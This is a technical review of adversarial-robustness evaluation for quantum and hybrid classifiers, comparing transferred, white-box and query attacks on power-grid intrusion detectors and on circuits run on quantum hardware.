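where $\mathbf h$ contains the backbone's features and $\mathbf q$ the circuit's measurements. The matrices $W_c$ and $W_q$ turn them into class scores. Training also sets $\gamma$, which starts at zero, so the model can use the circuit as much or as little as it needs.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the circuit with two larger classical heads. One computed sines and cosines of the same angles, like the Fourier series of a re-upload circuit, and the other was a small neural network. They trained each version three times and attacked 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255:

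| Model | Robust accuracy | With the added head switched off |
|---|---|---|
| No added head | 44.9% | – |
| Quantum head | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Fourier head | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| Neural-network head | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The quantum and Fourier heads differed by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.5. The quantum head's average contribution to the class scores peaked at no more than 0.036 during the first four epochs, then returned almost to zero as the model learned to classify the images without it.

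The audit also computed attacks on the model with its head switched off and transferred them to the complete model. These transferred attacks never succeeded where direct gradient attacks failed. If they had, the circuit might have been masking gradients useful to an attacker. Here the circuit hardly affected the decision, so an attacker could omit it from the calculation with almost no loss of effectiveness.

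This doesn't necessarily happen in every hybrid. In quantum transfer learning, the features have to pass through the circuit, so training can't bypass it. The audit covered one dataset and a model that could bypass its circuit, so it doesn't show how well a classical surrogate would work against a hybrid that depends on its quantum part.

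## Transferred attacks compared with white-box and query attacks

Researchers have to attack a target directly to learn whether one that survives a transferred attack is hard to fool. Islam and Shihavuddin did this with quantum and classical detectors of cyberattacks on power grids. One quantum detector kept 92% of its score under a transferred attack but only 2% under a white-box attack within the same perturbation budget.

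### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

A model's robust accuracy $R$ is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can check every allowed perturbation, so an experiment runs a particular attack $a$ and measures $R_a$, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. The attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so

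$$R \le R_a$$

A low $R_a$ proves that the model is vulnerable, but a high $R_a$ may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same idea in terms of the loss. It defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the highest average loss that allowed perturbations could cause, minus the loss that the attack achieves.

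Uesato and colleagues give an example that involves a transferred attack. A defense for ImageNet photographs used one network to clean each image before a second network classified it. Its designers had tested it with perturbations computed on the classifier alone. Under an attack of this kind, with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, the defended model was 75% accurate. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks together, accuracy fell to zero. The transferred attack did not expose this weakness, even though the surrogate was the target's own classifier. A classical surrogate usually has much less in common with a quantum target.

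Running several attacks gives a tighter bound if researchers combine the results input by input. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they give 50%. AutoAttack, which West and colleagues used on their VQCs, combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks in this way. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that individual attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

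A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend checking that a white-box attack succeeds more often than transferred attacks, query attacks and random noise. If one of these does better, the white-box attack is probably faulty, often because the model's gradients are uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defenses presented at one machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on FGSM alone, the only attack Khatun, Karim and Usman used to test their quantum residual network.

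Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on that minimum, and a better search may find a smaller one. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts these empirical upper bounds with certified lower bounds, which guarantee that no smaller perturbation can succeed. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on text classifiers, recommends reporting failed attacks with the search procedure used and not treating failure as evidence of robustness.

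### A benchmark on power-grid data

Islam and Shihavuddin used a public dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It comes from a testbed with two generators, two power lines and four relays, which disconnect a line when something goes wrong. Each row has 128 features, taken from electrical measurements and device logs. The detector classifies each row as either a cyberattack, such as false data or an injected command, or "natural". Of the 78,368 rows left after removing duplicates, 71% record cyberattacks.

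The benchmark has six classical model families: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a small neural network, and three ensembles of decision trees (random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM). It also has two quantum models, a VQC and a QSVM, both simulated exactly. Every model in the attack experiments receives the same eight compressed features, one per qubit for the quantum models, and has the same budget of 50 tuning trials. The QSVM's circuit rotates each qubit by an angle that depends on its feature, and links neighboring qubits with rotations that depend on the product of their two features.

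The attacker wants the detector to miss cyberattacks or raise false alarms. An adversarial perturbation may change each compressed feature by up to half a standard deviation (0.5σ). Perturbations of this size change 108 or 109 of the 128 original channels by more than 0.1σ on average. The main attack is 20-step PGD, run on 500 test rows.

The detectors are weak even without an attack. Their macro-F1 scores on the test rows range from 0.47 to 0.63, and guessing in proportion to the class sizes would score 0.50. A detector that labels every row "cyberattack" would score about 0.415, because its F1 would be 0.83 on the cyberattack class and zero on the natural class. A score close to zero means the detector misclassifies nearly every row.

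The low scores result mainly from making the comparison fair to the quantum models. On all 128 features, LightGBM scores 0.906. The QSVM has to compare every pair of training rows, so Islam and Shihavuddin limited the models in the comparison to 2,000 training rows. With 16 compressed features, this limit alone lowered LightGBM's score by about 0.2.

Even these scores are inflated, because the researchers split the data at random by row and 45.8% of the test rows have a near-copy in the training set. When they held out whole files instead, the QSVM scored 0.508 and XGBoost 0.523, which left almost no performance for an attack to reduce. They therefore kept the random split for most of the attack experiments and repeated the most important comparisons on held-out files.

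### How a badly fitted surrogate created an asymmetry

Attacks computed on the neural network, the main surrogate, lowered the VQC's score by 0.268, whereas attacks computed on the VQC lowered the network's score by only 0.058. The transfer ratio of 4.6 suggests that classical attacks harm quantum models much more than quantum attacks harm classical ones, which is the opposite of the one-way transfer West and colleagues reported.

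Islam and Shihavuddin traced the asymmetry to a missing option in the scikit-learn software library. Its neural-network classifier has no setting for class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count more during training. The network was therefore the only model trained without any correction for the imbalance in the data, where 71% of the rows are cyberattacks. A network can achieve a fairly low training loss on such data by labeling almost every row a cyberattack. This one labeled 96.6% of rows as cyberattacks and scored slightly worse than guessing. An attack could change few of its predictions, so the network looked robust.

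The researchers retrained the network with balanced weights and kept everything else the same. They also tried the classical support vector machine as a surrogate. Damage in this table is the loss of macro-F1 at a budget of 0.5σ:

| Surrogate | Clean score compared with guessing | Damage to the VQC | Damage to the surrogate from the VQC's attacks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without class weights | −0.031 | 0.268 | 0.058 | 4.6 |
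| Network with class weights | +0.035 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.9 |
| Support vector machine | +0.090 | 0.001 | 0.172 | 0.006 |

The ratio fell from 4.6 to 0.9 mostly because the retrained network took about four times as much damage from the VQC's attacks. Its own attacks did 21% less damage to the VQC but harmed the classical targets almost exactly as much as before, so it was no weaker as an attacker in general. A second network with class weights, written independently, gave a ratio of 1.0.

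The ratio of 0.006 is no better evidence that quantum models resist classical attacks. Attacks made with the support vector machine barely affected the VQC, but they also lowered the classical targets' scores by only 0.123 on average, compared with about 0.2 for attacks made with the networks. The support vector machine is also a different kind of model from the networks and more accurate, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

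With the same VQC and data, changing the surrogate moved the ratio from well above 1 to almost zero. The two correctly weighted networks gave ratios on either side of 1, or too close to 1 to suggest a direction. Islam and Shihavuddin therefore do not claim an asymmetry in either direction.

They did not find out exactly how the poor fit produced the extra damage to the VQC. The part of the perturbation specific to each input did nearly all the damage. The part shared by all inputs did not lower the VQC's score when used alone, which counts against the idea that the unweighted network pushed every input in the same general direction, towards the class it rarely predicted.

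Islam and Shihavuddin also tested whether adding the VQC to groups of three or five classical models, which vote with equal weight, would make the groups more robust. It should have done so if the VQC failed on different inputs from the classical models, but the groups' scores under attack fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.010.

### The QSVM under its own gradients

In the main attack, the neural network and the VQC faced PGD computed from their own gradients, while the other six models faced perturbations transferred from the neural network. Judged by this attack alone, the QSVM was the most robust of the eight models, but that ranking mixes white-box and transferred attacks.

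Attacking the QSVM directly takes only one more calculation. A support vector machine's decision is a sum of similarities to stored training examples $x_i$, with weights $c_i$ and an offset $b$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,k(x, x_i) + b, \qquad \nabla f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_x k(x, x_i)$$

In the QSVM, the simulator can differentiate the similarity $k$, which is the overlap between two encoded states. Li and colleagues calculated that a quantum device would need many circuit runs to obtain the same gradient.

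The neural network in the table is the one without class weights. The VQC's retention under transfer is calculated from the damage given above. The last column shows the lowest score from any attack on these eight features, including query attacks.

| Model | Clean score | Retention, transferred attack | Retention, own white-box attack | Lowest attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSVM | 0.563 | 0.886 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
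| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.838 | 0.214 | 0.110 |
| Classical support vector machine | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.243 | 0.143 |
| Random forest | 0.616 | 0.596 | – | 0.195 |
| LightGBM | 0.634 | 0.589 | – | 0.103 |
| XGBoost | 0.620 | 0.548 | – | 0.088 |
| VQC | 0.476 | about 0.44 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Neural network | 0.465 | source of the attack | 0.621 | 0.282 |

The transferred attack lowered the QSVM's score from 0.563 to 0.499, no better than guessing, which scores 0.500. The QSVM's retention was still 0.886 because it had started only 0.063 above guessing.

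The white-box attack reduced the QSVM's score to 0.013, far below chance, so the detector gave the wrong answer for almost every row. In the same run, a transferred attack left the detector with a retention of 0.917. The 0.886 in the table is an average over ten trainings of the surrogate.

Random noise of 0.3σ, the size at which the white-box attack did the most damage, left the QSVM with a score of about 0.5, so the white-box result depends on the direction of the perturbation. The transferred attack also left a score of about 0.5, even though its perturbation was larger. The transferred attack's direction may have contributed little against this target, which fits the earlier finding that its perturbations were no better aligned with the QSVM's gradient than random ones.

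Better surrogates narrowed the gap only a little. The QSVM kept 0.74 of its clean score under attacks from the network with class weights, 0.70 under those from the classical support vector machine, and 0.69 under those from XGBoost, all far above 0.023. An attacker limited to these surrogates would do much less harm than one who could simulate the circuit, and a defender who tested only with these surrogates would greatly overestimate the QSVM's robustness.

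Classical models also lost more of their score under white-box attacks than under transferred ones. Logistic regression kept 84% of its score under the transferred attack and 21% under its own white-box attack. The network with class weights kept only 8% under its own white-box attack. The best-matched comparison is between the two support vector machines, which received the same white-box attack. The QSVM kept 2.3% of its score, compared with 24.3% for the classical SVM, and scored lower from all ten random starting points. It was also lower in all 20 comparisons when the researchers trained both models on whole files and tested them on other files.

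Islam and Shihavuddin nevertheless don't conclude that quantum models are less robust in general. Two kernel machines can't represent all quantum and classical models, and the tree-based models have no gradients for an attack to use. Under the main attack, the quantum and classical models differed by a statistically significant amount in all 12 pairings, but the quantum model did better in some and worse in others.

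### White-box attacks can also be too weak

The classical support vector machine's retention of 0.243 comes from a perturbation of 0.1σ. At the full budget of 0.5σ, its retention under the same attack was 0.685, so the larger perturbation appeared to do less harm.

This happens because the model's kernel, the radial basis function, measures similarity by distance:

$$k(x, x_i) = e^{-\gamma\|x - x_i\|^2}$$

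A large perturbation moves the input away from all the stored examples, so every similarity approaches zero and the decision approaches the constant $b$. The detector then labels almost every row "cyberattack" and scores about 0.40. At 0.1σ, the input is still close enough to the stored examples for the attack to push the detector towards wrong labels, so it scores much lower.

An attacker with a budget of 0.5σ can choose a perturbation as small as 0.1σ, so robustness should be measured at the most damaging size within the budget. Carlini and colleagues treat a score that rises with the budget as a sign of a faulty attack. Comparing the two support vector machines only at 0.5σ would have given retentions of 0.685 and 0.064 and greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

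The result of a white-box attack also depends on the attacker's objective. Islam and Shihavuddin tried one that moved each input away from the QSVM's stored examples instead of raising the loss. Within 0.5σ, the QSVM still scored between 0.49 and 0.57. At 2σ, its score fell only to 0.441, because it gave 96% of the rows the same label. Someone who ran only this attack could have reported that the QSVM survived a white-box test.

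### Query attacks that see scores or only labels

Query attacks need neither a surrogate nor a gradient, so the same attack can be run on all eight models. The benchmark's two query attacks are Square search, which tries to do as much damage as possible within a fixed budget, and HopSkipJump, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a query attack based on random search, which the audit of QShield-Net also used. On images, the attack changes random squares of pixels and uses the target's class scores to tell which changes help. It doesn't use gradients, so uninformative gradients can't mislead it.

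*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) assumes an attacker who sees only the predicted label. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack first adds random noise to the input until the label changes. It then runs a binary search between the original and noisy inputs to find a point where the label switches. It tests small random changes around that point to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class. It steps in that direction and searches back towards the original again, aiming to get closer each time.

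With about 600 queries per input, the two attacks led to opposite conclusions about the QSVM's robustness. Square search lowered its score to 0.007, the lowest of all eight models, and the share of cyberattacks it caught fell from 68% to 1%. Against HopSkipJump, the QSVM was the hardest model to fool in nine of ten runs. The attack's median perturbation was 3.41σ for the QSVM, compared with 0.48σ for the VQC and between 0.01σ and 0.88σ for the classical models.

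Square search did slightly more damage than white-box PGD to both the QSVM (scores of 0.007 against 0.013) and the VQC (0.018 against 0.029). These differences are too small to suggest that the quantum models' gradients were seriously misleading. The gap was larger when the researchers defended the VQC by adding random noise to its inputs. Gradient attacks then left it with a score of 0.161, and Square search left it with 0.110.

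The tree-based models were also much less robust than they appeared under transferred attacks. XGBoost scored 0.340 under the transferred attack, 55% of its score without an attack, but only 0.088 under Square search.

### How random noise exposed HopSkipJump's error

HopSkipJump gave unstable results for the QSVM. The attack started from a different random point in each run, and the median perturbation ranged from 0.57σ to 4.99σ over ten runs. A single run could have ranked the QSVM among the classical models or far above them.

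The median also combines two very different groups of inputs. Of the 100 test rows, the QSVM labeled 33 as natural, and HopSkipJump typically needed a perturbation of only 0.02σ to change those labels. For the 67 rows labeled as cyberattacks, the median was 6.45σ. Because the 33 natural rows needed the smallest perturbations, the overall median falls between the 17th and 18th smallest values among the other 67. It can therefore change substantially if the attack does better or worse on only a few rows.

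Islam and Shihavuddin used random noise to show that many of the large values were wrong. They added three random perturbations of up to 0.5σ to each row. For 28 of the 67 rows, at least two of the three changed the QSVM's answer. The smallest successful perturbation for these rows can't be larger than 0.5σ, but HopSkipJump, which used about 600 guided queries per row, reported a larger one for 22 to 27 of them in each run.

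The likely cause is the halving step. Suppose that, along the path from a row to the noisy starting point at 6σ, the prediction changes from "cyberattack" to "natural" at 0.3σ, back to "cyberattack" at 0.8σ, and to "natural" again at 4σ. The search first tests the midpoint, 3σ, where the prediction is "cyberattack". It therefore continues only between 3σ and 6σ and ends at 4σ, although a perturbation just over 0.3σ would have worked.

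Islam and Shihavuddin tracked the predictions along random paths up to 0.5σ from each row. The QSVM's prediction changed more than once on 26% of the paths, compared with 17% for the classical support vector machine. They didn't count the changes along HopSkipJump's longer paths, so they describe this cause only as likely. HopSkipJump also overestimated some perturbations for LightGBM, so the error isn't specific to quantum kernels.

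They then gave the attack more queries, with new runs at each budget. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the median over all 100 rows:

| Queries per row | about 600 | about 2,800 | about 10,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSVM, all rows | 2.70σ | 1.71σ | 0.42σ |
| Neural network, all rows | 0.87σ | 0.77σ | 0.72σ |
| LightGBM, all rows | 1.07σ | 0.35σ | 0.18σ |
| QSVM, the 67 rows labeled as cyberattacks | 6.45σ | 5.18σ | 4.08σ |
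| Of the 28 rows sensitive to noise, average number placed beyond 0.5σ | 24.6 | 20.6 | 20.4 |

With about 10,900 queries, the QSVM no longer looked harder to fool than the neural network. By the rule set in advance, the small query budget had caused its apparent robustness. But most of the error remained, as the last two rows of the table show. The overall median fell so far because the attack now found perturbations within 0.5σ for 28% of the 67 difficult rows, up from 15%. Islam and Shihavuddin call this row-by-row analysis exploratory because they planned it after seeing the main result.

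*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal computing budgets among the reasons why robustness results are hard to compare. For the QSVM, however, an equal or larger budget wasn't enough, because HopSkipJump still overestimated many of the perturbations with 18 times the original number of queries. Random noise revealed the error with much less computation.

### Results on other data

Islam and Shihavuddin repeated the main tests on three other datasets. One records the control traffic of a laboratory gas pipeline. The other two are simulated power grids, with 14 and 118 connection points, in which half of the rows contain false measurements. The researchers set most of their criteria for a successful replication in advance. The verdicts in the table are theirs, and a dash means that they set no test:

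| Finding | Original data | Gas pipeline | 14-point grid | 118-point grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class weights change the transfer ratio by a large factor | 5.3 | no (1.1) | no (1.0) | no (1.0) |
| QSVM's retention is much higher under transfer than under white-box attack | by 0.89 | yes (0.56) | no (0.05) | no (0.08) |
| White-box attack leaves the QSVM with lower retention than the classical support vector machine | by 0.22 | partly (0.03) | no (0.08) | no (0.07) |
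| The perturbation size used for the reading changes the classical support vector machine's white-box retention | by 0.44 | partly (0.10) | no (0.02) | no (0.02) |
| HopSkipJump's result for the QSVM varies between runs (standard deviation as a share of the mean) | 41% | partly (12%) | – | – |
| Noise changes more of the QSVM's predictions than the classical support vector machine's | 1.9 times as many | no (0.97) | – | – |

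The surrogate problem did not recur on the other datasets because the networks there were already well fitted. On the gas data, correcting the weights moved the ratio only from 0.37 to 0.33. This still looks like an asymmetry, but the researchers again drew no conclusion about quantum models because the VQC started just 0.07 above guessing and so had little performance to lose.

The gap between transferred and white-box attacks was clear on the gas data but nearly absent on the simulated grids, probably because a budget of 0.5σ is too large there to show a difference. Random noise of that size already made the QSVM and most of the classical models label nearly every row as an attack, so using white-box access to choose the direction of the perturbation could add little.

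Smaller perturbations were more informative. At 0.1σ, Square search lowered the scores of all accurate models on the grids to between 0.28 and 0.33, while random noise of the same size left scores between 0.35 and 0.91. The QSVM had a clean score of at least 0.988 on both grids, so its vulnerability on the original data was not just due to poor detection.

The simulated grids also allowed a test of a more realistic attacker, whose changes must obey the physics of power flow. This attacker changes the estimated state of the grid (its voltages and their phase angles) and recalculates all the measurements from it. At 0.1σ, where σ measures the variation of the grid's state, a white-box attack under this restriction still lowered the QSVM's score to about 0.25 on both grids. The restriction weakened transferred attacks much more. Attacks from the neural network kept only a fifth to a third of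 their effect on the tree-based models at 0.1σ, and they no longer transferred at 0.5σ.

A similar restriction on the original data, which required the changes to all four relays to be consistent with one another, had an even clearer effect. An attack computed on the QSVM lowered the QSVM's own score to 0.006, but it lowered every other model's score by at most 0.033 more than random noise did.

### What each attack can establish

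| Attack | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred | An attacker without access to the target can cause errors. Matched noise shows how much of the damage depends on the surrogate. | The surrogate may be unsuitable, and the target's own gradients may still reveal a weakness. |
| White-box | The target is vulnerable within the budget. | The step count, objective or perturbation size may be wrong. Failure of several well-adapted attacks is the strongest experimental evidence of robustness. |
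| Square search, using scores | The target is vulnerable to someone who can see its class scores, even if it has no useful gradients. | It may need more queries, or randomness in the target may have disrupted the search. |
| HopSkipJump, using labels | A perturbation of the reported size changes the prediction. | A large reported size is only an upper bound, and a much smaller perturbation may work. |
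| Random noise | The prediction is unstable at that size, even without a chosen direction. | A chosen perturbation of the same size may still succeed. |

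## From simulated circuits to quantum hardware

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran entirely in simulation. A physical device adds a second transfer step, because a perturbation computed on a classical simulation of the circuit must still change the prediction when a quantum processor runs that circuit with imperfect gates and a limited number of measurements.

A perturbation may not transfer from a classical surrogate to a quantum model because the models have learned different functions. A simulated circuit and the same circuit on a device have identical trained parameters, so any loss of attack effectiveness between them comes from the hardware. The hardware experiments below test only the transfer from simulation to device, because they compute the attack on the target's own circuit.

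Suppose a two-class circuit predicts one class when the average measurement $\langle Z\rangle$ is positive and the other when it is negative. An estimate from $N$ runs of the circuit, called shots, has a standard error of $\sqrt{(1-\langle Z\rangle^2)/N}$. With 1,024 shots, this is at most 0.031. A true average of 0.54 is about 20 standard errors from zero, while an average of 0.07 is about two. Gate errors can also shift the average, and more shots do not remove that shift.

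Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, reported an early successful attack on quantum hardware. Their ten-qubit classifier distinguished medical scans of hands from scans of breasts with 97% test accuracy. They computed adversarial examples for the test images on a classical computer, and the quantum processor misclassified all of them. They noted that this requires high-quality hardware, and their two-qubit gates had an average fidelity above 99.4%.

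### An intrusion detector on an IBM processor

In October 2026, *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* compared attack success in simulation and on a quantum device. The classifier detects traffic from denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with requests. It compresses 78 traffic statistics into four features, and each feature sets the angle of one qubit. The four-qubit circuit has three trainable layers and 24 parameters. In simulation, it classified 92.2% of 500 test samples correctly.

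The researchers selected 50 samples of attack traffic that the simulated circuit classified correctly. They computed FGSM perturbations without simulating noise, then ran the original and perturbed samples on IBM Fez, a 156-qubit superconducting processor, with 1,024 shots each. They used perturbation budgets of 0.30 and 0.50, which are about 10% and 16% of the features' range of 0 to π.

| Samples misclassified as benign | Simulation | IBM Fez | 95% interval on Fez |
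|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0% | 0% | – |
| Budget 0.30 | 30% | 28% | 17–42% |
| Budget 0.50 | 70% | 74% | 60–84% |

The attack transferred without measurable loss, although 50 samples are too few to rule out a loss of ten points. Adapting the circuit to the processor's layout increased the number of two-qubit gates from 12 to between 27 and 42, creating more opportunities for hardware errors to interfere.

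An attacker who knows the trained circuit therefore doesn't need access to the device. An attacker with only a classical surrogate would first have to transfer the attack from the surrogate to the quantum circuit, a step this experiment doesn't test. The attack also changes the four compressed features directly, whereas a real intruder would have to shape network traffic to produce those changes.

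### Decision margin

The same study compared two detectors that had the same circuit design and similar accuracy but differed greatly in how easy they were to fool. It defines the decision margin as the median of $|\langle Z\rangle|$ over correctly classified attack samples. The first detector had a margin of 0.54. The second had a margin of 0.07 and an accuracy of 86.8%. The table shows how often FGSM and random noise fooled each one in simulation:

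| Budget | Narrow margin, FGSM | Narrow margin, random noise | Wide margin, FGSM | Wide margin, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48.9% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 53.3% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 60.0% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 91.1% | 26.7% | 71.7% | 3.5% |

The narrow-margin detector lost nearly half its detections at a budget of 0.05. The wide-margin detector lost 30% at 0.30 and about 70% at 0.50, so losing half would take a budget between six and ten times as large. The study gives the factor as roughly ten.

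The two detectors have different margins, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused their difference in vulnerability. The researchers trained the first with gradients and the second with a gradient-free method that stopped improving early, which could also explain the difference. They also varied training length within a single method, but the margins never fell below 0.22 and had no consistent relationship with vulnerability.

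Judging robustness from a margin also requires knowing how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. By the first-order condition given earlier, an attack succeeds when $\varepsilon A G$ exceeds the clean score $s$, so the required budget is about $s/(AG)$. Halving both $s$ and the gradient total $G$ leaves that budget unchanged.

### A weaker result on trapped ions

Transfer was much weaker in the July 2026 study *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*. The target, a smaller version of Wendlinger and colleagues' re-upload circuit, compresses each image of one of the four symbols into 16 features and encodes them on four qubits. Its test accuracy in simulation is 87.5%.

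The full PGD search, with the rising budget described earlier, ran only in simulation. It took 100 steps of 0.01 at each budget up to 1.0 and succeeded on 840 of 1,000 training images, but only 63 of those successes came at a budget of 0.1. The paper reports 1.07% accuracy under attack for just those 840 images. Its counts give an accuracy of about 10% for all 1,000.

The examples for the device came from a more restricted search. It could change a feature only where certain rotation gates loaded it, because a later stage of the study had to reproduce the changes physically. This search fooled the simulated circuit on 338 of the 885 images that it had classified correctly. The researchers ran 50 of these on AQT Ibex, a trapped-ion processor:

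| | Simulation | AQT Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original inputs | 100% | 64% |
| Accuracy on the adversarial inputs | 0% | 56% |

The simulated values follow from how the researchers chose the images. On the device, the classifier labeled 28 of the 50 adversarial images correctly, only four fewer than without the attack.

Hardware error was larger than the effect of the attack. For the original inputs, the four measured averages differed from their simulated values by a mean of 0.31, while the attack changed the simulated values by 0.17. The search also stopped at the first budget that worked, so many adversarial inputs probably ended up just past the decision boundary, where a small error could reverse the result. The Fez study used fixed budgets, and its device gave the same label as the simulator for 94% of the samples in a separate test.

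### Device noise as a defense

Noise weakened the attack on the trapped-ion device, so it might seem to offer some protection. Li and colleagues cite studies that report greater robustness from depolarizing noise, which randomizes the quantum state, and from crosstalk, in which operations on one qubit disturb another.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*. They ran a 20-qubit classifier that distinguishes handwritten Qs from Ts. Their robustness score depends on how much an attack shifts the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. The quantum classifier scored more than 64 times as high as a small classical network with similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise, which makes the output less sensitive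 to every change in the input.

However, lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Suppose noise halves every output, so that 0.54 becomes 0.27. A small change to the input then moves the log-odds only 38% as much, but the prediction still changes at the same input, where the output crosses zero. The signs of the gradient also stay the same, so FGSM produces the same perturbation. *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (2023) defines robustness as the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which this noise doesn't affect.

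Zhang and colleagues also simulated smaller quantum circuits without noise and compared them with classical networks of matching size. Neither kind was consistently more robust, which they take as evidence that noise explains the advantage on the processor. They contrast the simulated quantum scores of 0.040 to 0.105 with 0.33 on the processor, but the 0.33 came from an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier trained on clean images scored only 0.0089 on the processor, lower than any of the simulated quantum scores.

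The classical scores are just as hard to reconcile. A network with 167 parameters scored 0.075 in the simulations, but the 64-fold comparison implies a score below 0.00014 for a network of the same size in the main experiment. The two sets of scores don't seem to be on the same scale, so the simulations can't show how much of the advantage came from noise.

Real noise doesn't shrink every output equally, so it can move the decision boundary. The Fez study tested this in simulation by adding depolarizing noise after every gate and retraining the circuit at each noise level. The FGSM budget was 0.30:

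| Error probability per gate | Clean accuracy | Decision margin | FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 0.54 | 33.3% |
| 0.001 | 89.1% | 0.46 | 36.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 0.32 | 36.7% |
| 0.05 | 88.2% | 0.06 | 53.3% |

None of the noise levels made the attack less successful. The study concludes that noise makes attacks easier, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the highest level, which is far above the error rates reported for Fez. At a noise level of 0.001, closer to the device's actual rates, the attack fooled only two more samples out of 60.

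The trapped-ion result shows that noise can undo particular adversarial examples. But the same hardware misclassified 18 of the 50 original inputs, so its noise would be a poor defense. Gate errors also act differently from the Gaussian noise in QShield-Net, which changes the image before the model processes it.

### Measuring a gradient on a device

Noise can also affect the attacker's calculations. An attacker who can't simulate a circuit has to measure its gradient on a device, usually with the shifted-angle method mentioned earlier, called the parameter-shift rule. For a standard rotation gate with angle $x_i$, the rule is

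$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{2}\left[f\left(x + \tfrac{\pi}{2}e_i\right) - f\left(x - \tfrac{\pi}{2}e_i\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the average measurement and $e_i$ indicates that only angle $i$ changes. The rule is exact, even though the shifts are large. When the other angles are fixed, the output has the form $a + b\cos x_i + c\sin x_i$. Substituting this into the rule gives $-b\sin x_i + c\cos x_i$, which is the derivative.

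Computing an input gradient takes two circuits per encoding angle. The full re-upload circuit of Wendlinger and colleagues has 768 encoding angles, so one gradient requires 1,536 circuits. With 1,024 shots per circuit, that is about 1.6 million runs, compared with 1,024 for a single prediction. A PGD attack with 20 steps would take about 31 million runs for each image.

Even then, many of the signs could be wrong. If each shifted average is near zero, a derivative measured with $N$ shots per circuit has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, or 0.022 for 1,024 shots. The normal approximation gives these error rates:

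| True derivative | Chance of the wrong sign with 1,024 shots per circuit | Shots per circuit needed to reduce that chance to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | about 770 |
| 0.02 | 18% | about 4,800 |
| 0.005 | 41% | about 77,000 |

An error on one small derivative matters less, but an image can have hundreds of small derivatives. If every derivative were 0.005, FGSM would choose the right sign for about 59% of the features. The alignment would then be $A = 0.59 - 0.41 = 0.18$, so the attack would have less than a fifth of the first-order effect of an attack that used the exact gradient.

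Li and colleagues simulated circuits with up to ten qubits and 784 input features to test how many circuit runs a gradient-based attack needs. They used a version of FGSM that moves along the gradient itself and limits the overall length of the perturbation. For one 784-pixel image, the attack needed about 500 million runs to come within about 15% of the accuracy drop that an exact gradient produces. At 100 microseconds per run, this would take 15 hours.

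Larger inputs also had smaller gradients in these circuits, so the work required grew roughly as the cube of the number of features. Going from 16×16 to 28×28 images would multiply it by about 29. The factor of 16 mentioned earlier applies only if gradients stay the same size.

The number of circuit runs was much less of an obstacle in their hardware test, which used a four-qubit circuit with 12 features. They measured gradients on the processor ibm_boston and tested the resulting attacks on a noiseless simulation. Before the attack, all 100 images were classified correctly. With just two shots per feature, or 24 runs per image, the attack reduced accuracy to 42%. With 2,048 shots per feature, accuracy fell to 14%, close to the 10% achieved with an exact gradient.

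An attacker can also measure gradients for fewer features. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 test images and found that 15% of the pixels accounted for at least 90% of the total absolute gradient. They then attacked only those pixels, which reduced the number of circuit runs per image by a factor of about seven. To first order, this keeps about 90% of the average effect of attacking every pixel. It works when the important pixels are mostly the same from image to image, as they may be for two centered letters.

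### When the measurement cost matters

The measurement requirement protects only circuits that are too hard to simulate. The circuits that ran on hardware in these studies have at most 20 qubits, or about a million amplitudes. A general 50-qubit state has about $10^{15}$ amplitudes and would take about 18 petabytes to store at 16 bytes per amplitude. Some large circuits are easier to simulate because of their structure, so the number of qubits alone doesn't guarantee protection. Li and colleagues therefore present their simulations as evidence of how that requirement grows, not as a defense that works at the sizes they tested.

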